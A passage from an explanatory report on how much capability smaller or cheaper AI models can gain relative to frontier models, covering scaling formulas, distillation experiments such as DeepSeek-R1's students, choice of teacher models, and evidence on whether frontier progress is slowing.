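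Loss may also be a poor measure of what a model can do. To address this, the researchers fit scores on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, to the loss. The resulting gap in scores starts small, grows large, and then closes. They acknowledge that this convergence is partly built in, because MMLU has a maximum score. They also acknowledge that a small difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn arithmetic to predict them.

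Long tasks are harder because a single mistake can ruin the result. Gundlach and colleagues model a multi-step task by raising the score for one step to the power of the number of steps. Under this formula, the leader's advantage lasts longer but peaks lower. The lower peak is partly an artefact of their data. No AI model in it scored above 80%, so the formula cannot give more than 0.8⁵, or 33%, on a five-step task.

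Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked at models that make very few mistakes. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot correct itself, the longest task it completes with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For an even chance of success, a model that is 99% accurate per step can manage 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can manage 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

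The team then ran an experiment with Qwen and Gemma models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, all small by the definition used here. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers and had to keep a running total as the researchers named one word at a time. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. When answering without reasoning first, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and smaller models failed sooner. The task required no extra knowledge or planning, so size seems to improve reliability itself. The models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Increasing model size did not fix this, but having the models write out their reasoning did, so small models can use reasoning to handle longer tasks at a higher cost per answer.

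The two models in the first table can therefore converge in loss while diverging in the length of the tasks they complete. At year ten the gap in loss is down to 0.09 nats, but the leader's loss above the floor is a seventh of the follower's. If mistakes per step are proportional to that loss, the leader can complete tasks seven times as long, and this ratio grows by 22% every year.

The MIT group reached much the same conclusion a year later in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three of the original researchers. The paper proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, and almost nothing grows that slowly. The same mistakes can be measured as an error rate, which has a limit because it cannot fall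 below zero, or as the number of nines in a model's reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on), which has no limit.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, a research organisation that measures tasks by how long they take people. They assume that the length of the longest task a frontier model can complete in half of its attempts doubles every seven months. Using updated growth rates (1.36 for hardware, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.0 for investment), they model the fixed-budget developer as following the same path at 55% of the leader's speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Their formulas give the following values.

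| Years after the start | Longest task, leader | Longest task, fixed budget | Success on four-hour tasks, leader | Success on four-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

The figures are simplified and not a forecast. Over the five years, the leader's advantage would shrink from 46 percentage points to 8 for a customer with four-hour tasks, but grow from a factor of 14 to more than 200 for a customer who wanted to hand over whole projects.

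### The same gain also lifts the leader

Two years before *Meek Models*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, started from the same trends and put the emphasis on the leaders. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Their "compute efficiency" thus covers cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. When it improves, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect. A given amount of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

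The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, and at the rates in *Meek Models*, a developer could match its loss for about $108,000 in 2028. But the leader could also spend $100 million in 2028 and would get a far better model.

In an example from Pilz and colleagues, improving efficiency lets large investors reach a capability first, then companies with moderate budgets, then individuals. By the time individuals have it, the large investors have moved on to capabilities that nobody else has. The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares the efficiency gains, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. In practice, leaders have raised their budgets faster than others and have stopped publishing many of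 their methods, both of which increase their advantage. Paid access, published weights and theft reduce that advantage by letting others use a capability without training a model for it themselves.

The two papers agree on the mechanism. Pilz and colleagues accept that followers catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. They add that a ceiling can be practical as well as technical. A voice-controlled device that needs to understand only a few commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. The papers disagree about how many valuable abilities have a ceiling within reach, and the formulas for loss cannot settle that.

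*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries and, unlike the previous two papers, lets the follower learn directly from the leader. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by picking up the leader's methods, so this help shrinks as the follower gets closer. In the paper's example, that share is about 11%, the follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up rather than six. The numbers are illustrative, but the same logic applies to distillation. The more a developer relies on a teacher model, the less reliably its recent speed predicts how fast it would progress alone.

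### Reaching a fixed level or staying ahead

Some tasks require only a fixed level of capability, so a leader's advantage only determines how long it takes other models to reach that level. A model that can translate a contract correctly remains useful however good other models become. The same is true of some dangerous tasks, and Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reproducing a known software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps toward a biological weapon. Once a model can do either reliably, most of the potential harm is already possible, and a better model elsewhere does not remove it.

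In a contest, however, the result depends on being better than an opponent who is also improving. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where a slightly faster trader can capture the profit, and lawsuits, where one side wins by defeating the other's argument. A leader can keep winning such contests even as its measured advantage becomes very small.

Board games show both cases at once. In a standard model of games, player i beats player j with probability

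γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

where γ is a player's strength. In experiments with several board games, strength grew as a power of training compute. Against a human champion, whose strength is fixed, both a cheap program and an expensive one end up winning almost every game, and a budget smartphone can now do this at chess. Against each other, the expensive program wins more and more often as the difference in compute grows. This can stop when play is close to perfect, since extra strength then has little left to improve.

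Competition between developers can also bring their models closer together in performance. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers who invest to beat each other in comparisons. In their model, performance converges if returns to investment diminish and developers improve at least in proportion to how far behind they are. The second condition nearly assumes the result, but data from LM Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, provide some evidence for it. For every ten points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained about five additional points. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%. The votes cover models of every size and price, and voters may see little difference between two good answers, so the narrowing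 may not extend to long or difficult work.

Many capabilities belong in both categories, depending on their use. Breaking into a computer that nobody has updated takes a fixed level of skill, which cheap models can reach, but if the owner uses a frontier model to find and repair flaws, the attacker has to compete with that model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their advantage for defence in this way, and could run many more copies of their models than an attacker even if performance levelled off. They do not expect this to work everywhere. In biology, a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

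## Training experiments on how much capability a smaller model can take on

Researchers measure how much of a large model's ability fits into a small one by training students of different sizes on the same teacher, or by changing the teacher and keeping the student the same. These experiments are needed because a formula for compute and loss can predict when a follower would catch up with a leader, but not how much ability a smaller model can take on. Nearly all of this work concerns models with few parameters, which are not necessarily cheap to run or made by companies with little compute.

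### A scaling law for distillation

The most systematic experiments come from Apple's *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Each student matched its teacher's probabilities at every token, as in the original 2015 method, but the loss gave no weight to the correct next token. The teacher and student trained on different parts of the text, so any benefit had to come from what the teacher had learned in general.

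To separate the influences on the student, the team distilled six teachers, from 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, into students of many sizes at fixed compute budgets. It also kept four students fixed and changed the size and training text of their teachers. The results fit a formula for the student's loss, L_S:

L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d · L_alone))^(1/f)]^(−c₁ · f)

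L_T is the teacher's loss. The last bracket in the first line describes the student, which has N parameters and trains on D tokens, and it shrinks as either number grows. A student of unlimited size with unlimited text would therefore match the teacher's loss. The factor g is how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the teacher's loss falls. L_alone is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, so the ratio L_T / L_alone compares how well the teacher and student learn. When this ratio passes d, g begins to rise at a different rate, and f sets how abrupt that change is. The other letters are constants the team estimated from the data. The formula predicts losses to within about 1%, even for models stronger than those used to estimate the constants.

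The formula doesn't include the teacher's size or the amount of text it trained on. A large teacher trained briefly and a smaller one trained for longer produce equally good students if both teachers have the same loss, so the smaller one is the better choice because it costs less to run.

### The capacity gap

A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g. Suppose one improvement in the teacher lowers L_T by 0.10 and raises the rest of the formula by 0.06. The student's loss then falls by 0.04. If the next improvement also lowers L_T by 0.10 but raises the rest by 0.12, the student's loss rises by 0.02. This is the capacity gap, the finding that beyond some point a stronger teacher produces a worse student. In the experiments, the divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities grew with every improvement in the teacher, until it raised the student's loss by more than the lower L_T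 reduced it.

Earlier researchers had mostly described the gap between teacher and student as a difference in size. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher can also become too good for its student by training for longer. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which a model learns by combining patterns, and the combined strength of those patterns is limited. In an invented example, a task has four equally important patterns, each with a true strength of 1. The squares of a model's strengths can add up to at most 1, and the student can represent only one of the four patterns.

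| Patterns the teacher can represent | Strength it gives each | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.47 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

The teacher improves by spreading its limited strength over patterns the student cannot represent. The student then copies a weakened version of the only pattern it can represent. Real networks are far more complicated, but student performance rose and fell in the same way when the team trained small networks on an artificial puzzle with easy and hard cases.

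The gap determines which teacher to use but does not limit what a small model can do. A student with more parameters can learn from a better teacher, and it also needs a better one to benefit. In one set of experiments, with 20 tokens of text per parameter, every teacher gave a 198-million-parameter student a lower loss than ordinary training did. A 1.82-billion-parameter student benefited only from teachers trained with the largest budget, 10²¹ FLOP. Small models that are already good will therefore get less from an old teacher.

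### When distillation saves compute

With the usual approximations, the total cost of producing a distilled student is

compute ≈ 6 · N · D + 2 · N_T · D + 6 · N_T · D_T

where N_T is the teacher's parameter count and D_T the number of tokens it trained on. The three terms are the cost of training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. Take a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens. The terms come to about 1.2 × 10²⁰, 2.8 × 10²⁰ and 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so training the teacher accounts for 94% of the total.

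Whether distillation saves compute therefore depends first on whether the teacher has to be trained for a single student. Busbridge and colleagues found that if it does, training the student in the ordinary way is always better. Distillation can be more efficient if the teacher already exists, will serve many students or has other uses, but only if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training is at least as good.

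Distillation could save a moderate amount of compute. The researchers estimate that a student of 500 million parameters could reach a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters of the usual compute, and one of 10 billion could reach 2.2 with about half. An appendix labels these figures as including the teacher's training, but that contradicts the paper's main result, so they probably exclude it.

With unlimited text, the best possible distillation gives the same loss as ordinary training of a model of the same size. Distillation gets a small model to its limit sooner but does not raise the limit. If this also holds for more advanced skills, distillation will improve small models only until they reach that limit, and further gains will have to come from better designs and better training text.

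A developer does not need a frontier model as the teacher. If the developer pays for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, and extra money should go into training the teacher on more text. A student larger than its teacher can outperform it, although a very long distillation pulls the student back to the teacher's level. In one comparison in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a distilled student also outscores its teacher on most benchmarks.

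These experiments leave most questions about distilling reasoning open. The models were too weak for it, and most scored close to chance on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and on MMLU. Their training text came from the general web and contained little material for learning to reason. The students were also trained from scratch on the teacher's probabilities, whereas a typical reasoning student is already pretrained and learns from text the teacher wrote. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for teacher-written text but did not test this.

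### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups tried to distil ChatGPT from its text alone. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT conversations and reported that the resulting models were almost as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators. They started from GPT-2 and Meta's first LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and used up to 150 million tokens of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

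About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal or better. But the imitators were no more accurate than the original LLaMA models on tests of knowledge, problem-solving and programming, and they were less accurate on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure. In one example, the imitator's answer to a question about machine learning was completely wrong, though it had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary.

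When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, its accuracy on that benchmark rose quickly toward ChatGPT's. Imitation did little to improve the model on tasks the examples didn't cover. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding conversations, and the researchers advised open developers to focus on better base models.

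### The students of DeepSeek-R1

Less than two years later, the same basic technique produced small models that were very good at mathematics. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported fine-tuning six open models, four of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, with no reinforcement learning afterward. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt, averaged over many tries. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming puzzles.

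| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The AIME score falls from 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter student to 28.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but the MATH score falls only from 94.3% to 83.9%. Both students can solve most MATH problems, so an easy benchmark like this can make a small student look almost equal to a much larger one.

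The smaller student fails 2.8 times as often as the larger one on MATH (16.1% of problems against 5.7%) and 2.6 times as often on AIME (71.1% against 27.4%). The loss of reliability is thus similar on both tests, although the gap in scores is much smaller on MATH. This loss matters when a task has many steps. If each step were as hard as a MATH problem and one failure ruined the result, R1 would have an even chance of completing about 25 steps, the 32-billion-parameter student about 12 and the 1.5-billion student about 4.

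The smallest students also had some help in mathematics, because DeepSeek started the 7-billion and 1.5-billion students from Qwen models that Alibaba had specialised in the subject. The two larger Qwen students started from general models. The smallest student does worse outside mathematics, scoring only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%. The choice of base model could also matter more than size. A 70-billion-parameter student based on Meta's Llama scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the 32-billion Qwen student.

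A small student can recover some of its lost accuracy by using more computation. When the 7-billion-parameter student answered each AIME question 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, its score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, which is higher than R1's score in a single attempt. But 64 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model, if the answers are equally long.

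R1 has 671 billion parameters but, like its base model V3, uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student uses all of its parameters for every token, so it needs about a twenty-first of R1's memory but 86% of its arithmetic per token. At five bits per parameter, the student takes up 20 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card, while R1 would need about 420 gigabytes. Distillation to this size therefore spreads capability to ordinary hardware but saves little computation. The student mainly benefits someone who runs a single copy, because a company with thousands of simultaneous users can share R1's memory among them. The 1.5-billion-parameter student needs about 25 times less computation than R1, but it loses much more ability than the larger student.

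### What reasoning traces changed

The 2023 imitators learned mainly from finished answers, while R1's examples include its reasoning traces, with false starts, checks and corrections. The examples also average about 5,400 tokens and total some 4.3 billion, almost thirty times the largest amount in Gudibande and colleagues' experiments.

The base models and the tests had changed as well as the traces. The Qwen models of 2024 were far stronger to begin with than LLaMA had been, and DeepSeek tested the students in mathematics, science and programming, which its examples covered heavily. This fits the 2023 findings that imitation worked for the material in the examples and that a better base model helped more than extra data. R1's success did not show that a small model can copy everything a large one can do.

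Training the 32-billion-parameter student on these examples two or three times takes roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about a thousand times as much. Training this brief can hardly give a model a new body of knowledge, and several newer experiments suggest that it mostly teaches the model to use what it already has.

*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) describes a student that trained on fewer than 920 examples and still reasoned better than both its base model and models trained only with reinforcement learning. The student's answers contained more logical connectives, and it more often tried several approaches and commented on its own progress. In *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.1% on MATH-500 after training on 131,000 traces, which matched DeepSeek's student of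 the same size, trained on 800,000. It needed less data because it also learned from traces with wrong answers, which developers normally throw away, as examples of what to avoid.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using students of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It measured the share of mathematics problems each student could solve at least once in several attempts before on-policy distillation, and the share it solved in a single attempt afterward. The second figure was always lower, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. Distillation made the students more reliable, but the gain could have come entirely from problems they could already solve occasionally. The comparison cannot rule out that they also learned to solve some new problems and lost the ability to solve others.

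The Hindustan Times cites a study, published in the July 2026 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, in which a small DeepSeek model's score rose from 14.6% to 45.8% with 800,000 examples. The test was in mathematics, so the result does not show how well a small model can learn to act as an agent. The article is about Chinese companies distilling American models, but the teacher in this study was DeepSeek's own strongest model, so the gain does not show how well American models work as teachers.

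### Distillation or reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher, using the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. It trained one copy through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and science, with 512 attempts per step, or over five million attempts in all. That copy scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled copy scored higher on all three, at 72.6%, 62.1% and 57.2%.

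Below that size, reinforcement learning sometimes failed. DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model produced no meaningful gains on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and could not use the extra length to correct mistakes. Another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math, did improve, reaching 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training text could not have included reasoning traces from such models. Small models can therefore discover some reasoning on their own, but the distilled 7-billion-parameter student, built on a newer base model, scored 55.5%.

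The comparison favours distillation partly because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Training R1 and its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, took 142,000 GPU hours on top of V3's pretraining. Generating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Busbridge and colleagues likewise found that distillation saved compute when someone else had already trained the teacher.

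DeepSeek also tested only one recipe for reinforcement learning, and in practice the method can be combined with distillation. The company expected that adding reinforcement learning would substantially improve its distilled models. But for this base model at this time, the 25.6-point difference on AIME is a fair measure of what a larger teacher contributed. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the existing level may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

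### Choosing a teacher

In experiments with reasoning traces, the stronger model was not always the better teacher, so a developer without access to the strongest model is not necessarily at a clear disadvantage. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project to build open training data for reasoning models, had several teachers answer questions under the same settings and trained students on the answers. QwQ-32B, a small model by the definition used here, was a better teacher than R1 by 1.9% in programming and 2.6% in mathematics. R1 was clearly the stronger model, leading QwQ-32B by 8% on GPQA Diamond and 23% on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

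This looks like the capacity gap but may have a different cause. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's loss was enough to predict its effect on the student. With reasoning traces, a teacher's test score is not enough, because two teachers can solve the same problem in very different ways. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared a wide range of teachers and found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models write concise traces, while R1's are more detailed. A student may learn better from one style than another for reasons unrelated to the teacher's strength.

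Very small students seem to need simpler traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), students of up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers, and they did better with shorter traces. Mixing long and short traces, or traces from large and small teachers, worked better than using either kind alone. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did learn a good deal from R1's long traces, but DeepSeek did not compare them with shorter ones, which might have worked even better.

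Training on more of a good teacher's outputs can also stop helping the student. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that after its reasoning model had been fine-tuned on reasoning traces, adding more traces from Qwen3 32B made it worse. The paper takes this as a sign that learning by imitation was close to its limit. The next step was instead to train the model to prefer the better of two answers. In this method, called delta learning, the difference between the two answers matters more than the quality of either one.

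Among teachers that are good enough, the strongest is not always the best choice, and a small open-weight model can be better. A company that blocks access to its frontier model therefore might not stop others from training good small ones. But these results compare teachers of a similar generation. R1 and QwQ-32B were released within months of each other, and both were far better reasoners than the students. The results do not show that a student could keep improving for years with the same teacher, and the *Olmo 3* result suggests that it could not.

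### What students lose

Factual recall shows the clearest loss. Gudibande and colleagues found that smaller models scored lower on Natural Questions as they were trained on more ChatGPT conversations, even though ChatGPT knows far more than they do. Facts have to be learned one at a time, unlike a method of reasoning, which applies to many problems.

DeepSeek tested its students only in mathematics, science and programming, so its published results don't show how much factual knowledge they lost. Its comparison of larger models does suggest that such knowledge can fall much more than mathematical ability. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 63.6% on AIME, not far below the full o1 model's 79.2%, but on SimpleQA, a test of little-known facts, it scored 7.0% against 47.0%. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model or whether o1-mini was distilled from o1, so these scores are evidence about a cheaper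 model and only indirect evidence about a small one.

Students can also lose breadth. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student was 3 points behind R1 on MATH-500 but more than 9 behind on GPQA Diamond, where a question may require knowledge of biology or chemistry as well as careful reasoning. Most of the 800,000 training examples contained only one question and one answer, and DeepSeek warned that this might limit R1 in longer conversations. Students trained only on those examples would probably have the same weakness.

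### Learning to act as an agent

A small model that uses tools well can look up facts it has not stored, so poor recall matters less. To distil an agent, a developer records a teacher model's complete attempts at a task. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), each recording contains the instructions, the task, and the teacher's sequence of actions with their results, such as a search query and the pages it found. The student learns to predict each action from everything before it. These recordings are harder to collect than single answers because the teacher has to carry out the whole task in a working environment.

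The smaller models distilled from R1 provide little evidence about software engineering, because R1 itself improved on V3 much less there than in mathematics. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real programs, compared with 42.0% for V3. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 doubled V3's score. DeepSeek attributed R1's modest engineering results to a shortage of suitable training tasks.

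Small agents also have trouble with long recordings. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses agents that keep acting without getting closer to an answer. One approach it tested was shortening the teacher's examples. When the teacher had needed four or more steps to answer a question, the researchers showed it its own successful solution and had it solve the question again with fewer searches. This is similar to giving a small student model shorter reasoning traces.

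Even a tiny model can become fairly competent in a narrow environment by imitation. *ZeroHero* (2026) trained agents of 5, 10 and 50 million parameters from scratch on expert demonstrations. The smallest has one three-hundredth as many parameters as DeepSeek's smallest student. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agents completed at most 3.4% of tasks after training on the smallest set of demonstrations. With the largest set, the 5-million-parameter agent completed 49.6%, the 10-million-parameter agent 56.8% and the 50-million-parameter agent 58.0%. In the survival game Crafter, all three sizes ended up with between 8.6 and 8.8 of 22 possible achievements. Adding demonstrations helped much more than adding parameters, much as a few thousand targeted examples had in 2023. These results apply to specialised tools and not general assistants, because an agent that can shop in one simulated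 store may be useless anywhere else.

Results were less orderly in the third environment, where the agent had to notice when a household instruction was ambiguous and ask the right question. The 10-million agent completed 5.2% of tasks with the smallest set of demonstrations, 7.5% with 8,020 recorded steps, and 67.2% with the largest set. It also beat the 50-million agent, which completed only 41.0%. Testing only up to 8,020 steps would have made the task seem beyond a model of the smaller size.

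## Whether progress at the frontier is slowing

Small models learn partly from stronger ones, so a slowdown at the frontier would eventually slow them as well. Many people thought a slowdown had begun in late 2024, and again in 2025. The evidence concerns the most capable models of their time, whatever their size or price. Nearly all are closed, and some of the newest are available only inside the companies that built them.

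### The claims of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. These claims were about pretraining, which is only one stage of training. If they were right, a larger pretraining run would bring a smaller improvement than before, and the frontier would flatten unless developers found another use for their compute.

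OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model at the time and cost 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1, ten weeks older, was better at mathematics and science. GPT-5 followed in August and disappointed people who had expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By then the claim had broadened to say that progress as a whole was slowing, because even GPT-5, a reasoning model, was only a modest advance. If that was right, releases after August 2025 should have brought smaller gains than earlier ones.

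### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark cannot test these predictions, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later models score close to the maximum on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers several years. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

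score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The table shows two invented benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 160, both with an α_b of 0.2.

| Model's capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
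|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |

The last ten points of capability raise the score by 10 percentage points on the easier benchmark and by 38 on the harder one. Someone who watched only the easier benchmark would think progress had almost stopped.

An algorithm searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. Only differences between capability and difficulty matter in the formula, so the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

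A hard benchmark can become useless within months. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist, and a colleague collected 50 unpublished research problems that each take a leading physicist about a day. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* reports that leading models solved about 60% of them in preliminary tests in September 2026. By the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered 49 of the 50 correctly, after it found errors in some of the human solutions. Future models can improve on that score by at most one problem, however much more capable they are.

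The index reduces each model to a single number, which can hide uneven abilities. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Ho and colleagues also say that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism.

### The frontier since 2023

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models since September 2024. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by about 14.

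GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about two points above the trend line for models without reasoning, so by this measure pretraining was still working. The model disappointed people because o1, a reasoning model, had already reached 142.7. GPT-5 scored 150.0, less than three points above o3 and o3-pro, which OpenAI had released in the preceding four months, but almost 24 points above GPT-4. People who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 overlooked the reasoning models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

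The prediction about later releases also failed. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, the record score rose by 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 14.9 points a year. The public record up to mid-2026 is therefore consistent with steady progress at the frontier.

No model released between then and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. Two months without a record is not unusual, since o1 held the record for more than three. The 90% interval around Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159 to 166, which includes the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

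In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace without sorting models by type. In the best fit, the frontier rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 (90% interval 6 to 11) and 15 points a year afterward (13 to 18). April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models came out, but the method requires the two lines to meet, so it may turn a sudden jump in September into an earlier bend. The analysis also did not test whether a smooth curve would fit as well as two lines. Ho and colleagues found a similar break, but when they tried their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

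The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic objection, that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because a small step in score may be a large step in ability or the reverse. If so, the ECI cannot show an acceleration. But the order of models is still enough to refute the claim that the frontier had stalled. Thirteen reasoning models set new records in 21 months, compared with ten models without reasoning in the two years before GPT-4.5.

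Recent progress may also have been faster than public models suggest. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models on the company's own version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

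This is weaker evidence about the frontier than it seems. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of Anthropic's gain also came from catching up with its rivals, which does not advance the frontier.

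### The length of tasks

METR's own measure has units that are easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of model success against the logarithm of human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

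| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 289 minutes |

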